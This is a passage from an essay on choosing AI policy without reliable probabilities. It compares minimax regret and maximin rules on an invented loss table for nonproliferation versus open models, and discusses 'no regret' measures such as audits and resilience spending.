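No real track record, however good, could reveal that a forecaster habitually says 1 percent when the true probability is one in a million. The post compares two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead, you would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under another. In the worked example, the difference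 between 1 percent and one in a million decides whether resilience is worth anything.

This is a strong objection to relying on any particular figure, but a much weaker reason to rank catastrophe low. The AI Futures Project points out that nobody has a precise model of how AI will erode social trust either, and Narayanan and Kapoor still list that among the risks that matter. If the lack of a well-founded probability removes the 40 from the list, it probably removes the 25 as well. In the AI as Normal Technology post, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on advocates of restriction, but that standard is for judging policies and hardly applies to resilience.

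The example also illustrates, with a number, the reply that every choice, including inaction, implies a threshold. A government that accepts the other figures in the example and still declines to build resilience is acting as though *q* were below 0.67 percent, or as though it had a better use for the money. One reader of the post made a similar point, asking what justifies its confidence that restricting AI would *increase* the risk if forecasts are so unreliable. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let people check afterwards who was right, though this helps little with extinction.

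The reply about thresholds proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest. A government may refuse to license models because it thinks it has no right to, in which case its refusal is not evidence about *q*. Calculating a threshold also doesn't establish whether the true probability is above or below it. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, criticize researchers who adopt a probability with little credible basis because their method requires one. The implied threshold is best used to ask decision-makers who act as if the probability were below 1 in 150 whether they have a reason to think so.

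### Choosing without probabilities

Economists have rules for choosing when no probability is available. The least controversial is to discard any *dominated* option, meaning one that never does better than some alternative and does worse in at least one possible situation. Dominitz and Manski say there are reasonable ways to choose among the remaining options, but no single best way.

One reasonable way to rank the options is by *regret*, the difference between how an option turns out and how the best option for that situation would have turned out. The *minimax regret* rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. This suits the dilemma Narayanan and Kapoor describe for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence but would worsen the risks of normal technology, while spreading open models would do the reverse.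 The losses in this table are invented.

| | If AI is normal technology | If AI becomes uncontrollable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation | Loss 30, regret 20 | Loss 600, regret 0 | 20 |
| Resilience through open models | Loss 10, regret 0 | Loss 900, regret 300 | 300 |

On these figures, the minimax regret rule favours nonproliferation, as does the cruder *maximin* rule, which avoids the worst outcome. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people confuse the two rules, although they agree only in special cases. If nonproliferation barely helped against an uncontrollable AI, the loss would be 895 instead of 600. Maximin would still favour nonproliferation, because it would save 5 units in the worst case. Minimax regret would favour open models, because their largest regret would be only 5, while nonproliferation would still have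 a regret of 20 if AI is normal.

The choice depends heavily on how much nonproliferation would help if AI became uncontrollable, even for someone who uses probabilities. If the loss under nonproliferation would be 600 in that case, nonproliferation is the better bet when the chance of uncontrollable AI exceeds 20 ÷ 320, or 6.25 percent. If the loss would be 895, the chance has to exceed 80 percent.

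Narayanan and Kapoor aren't consistent about this estimate, since elsewhere in the essay they argue that most nonproliferation measures increase the risks they are meant to reduce. One of their examples is giving an AI system access to a user's search history so that it can judge whether a request is malicious, which also makes the system more powerful. If restriction made things worse in both columns, open models would be the better choice whatever the probability. Their argument may well hold for letting AI systems make more of the safety decisions, but it is harder to see how it applies to keeping a model's weights secret.

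Minimax regret's weakness is that it gives remote possibilities as much weight as likely ones, so whoever chooses the columns can determine which policy wins. For example, we could add a column in which open models quickly lead to cures for most diseases, with a loss of 400 under nonproliferation and none under openness. The largest regret from nonproliferation would then be 400, and the rule would favour open models. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake outweighs any doubt about the odds. The same reasoning could be used to justify openness by supposing that its benefits might be infinite.

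A ranking can use probabilities for some uncertainties and regret for others. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses 100 models of the climate and the economy. It averages over uncertain quantities within each model, but it assigns no agreed probabilities to the models and looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them. That policy cuts emissions faster. An analyst of AI could likewise use averages for questions with past data, such as how often screening catches a suspicious DNA order, and use regret for the dispute over what AI will become.

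### What robust policies can settle

Some measures reduce the loss in every column. Narayanan and Kapoor call them "no regret" policies, and people who disagree about much else support them. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for Asterisk with people who worked on "AI 2027", endorses independent audits of AI developers, stronger whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. It also opposes giving AI systems autonomous control of critical systems.

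Sunstein's view of precaution leads to a similar conclusion. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), he accepts that "a large margin of safety" makes sense where nobody can put a probability on a catastrophe, but wants regulators to achieve it by the least costly means. In the invented example, that means starting with resilience.

Robust policies don't resolve the original dilemma. Suppose an early warning system reduces the loss by 5 if AI is normal and by 50 if it becomes uncontrollable, whatever else governments do. Every loss in the regret table falls, but the regrets don't change. Governments should build the system, but they will still have to decide about open models. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage open releases for now. The AI Futures Project thinks governments should consider the possibility that AI will be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced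 when they settle such trade-offs. The two groups are working together on ways to measure which future is arriving. Unlike another audit requirement, such measurements could narrow the disagreement.

A "no regret" policy is safe to adopt whatever happens, but it can still be a worse use of money than another policy. In the example, resilience does more good than harm at a *q* of 1 percent but still ranks behind the remedy for the systemic risk.

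But many defences against AI-assisted attacks, such as faster vaccine production, have side benefits. If these are worth *b*, the threshold becomes (*C* − *b*) ÷ (*r* × *L*). If the resilience programme has side benefits of 2 units, it is worth 2.5 at a *q* of 1 percent, which puts it back in first place. Since *b* is now larger than *C*, the programme would be worth having even if the chance of an AI catastrophe were zero.
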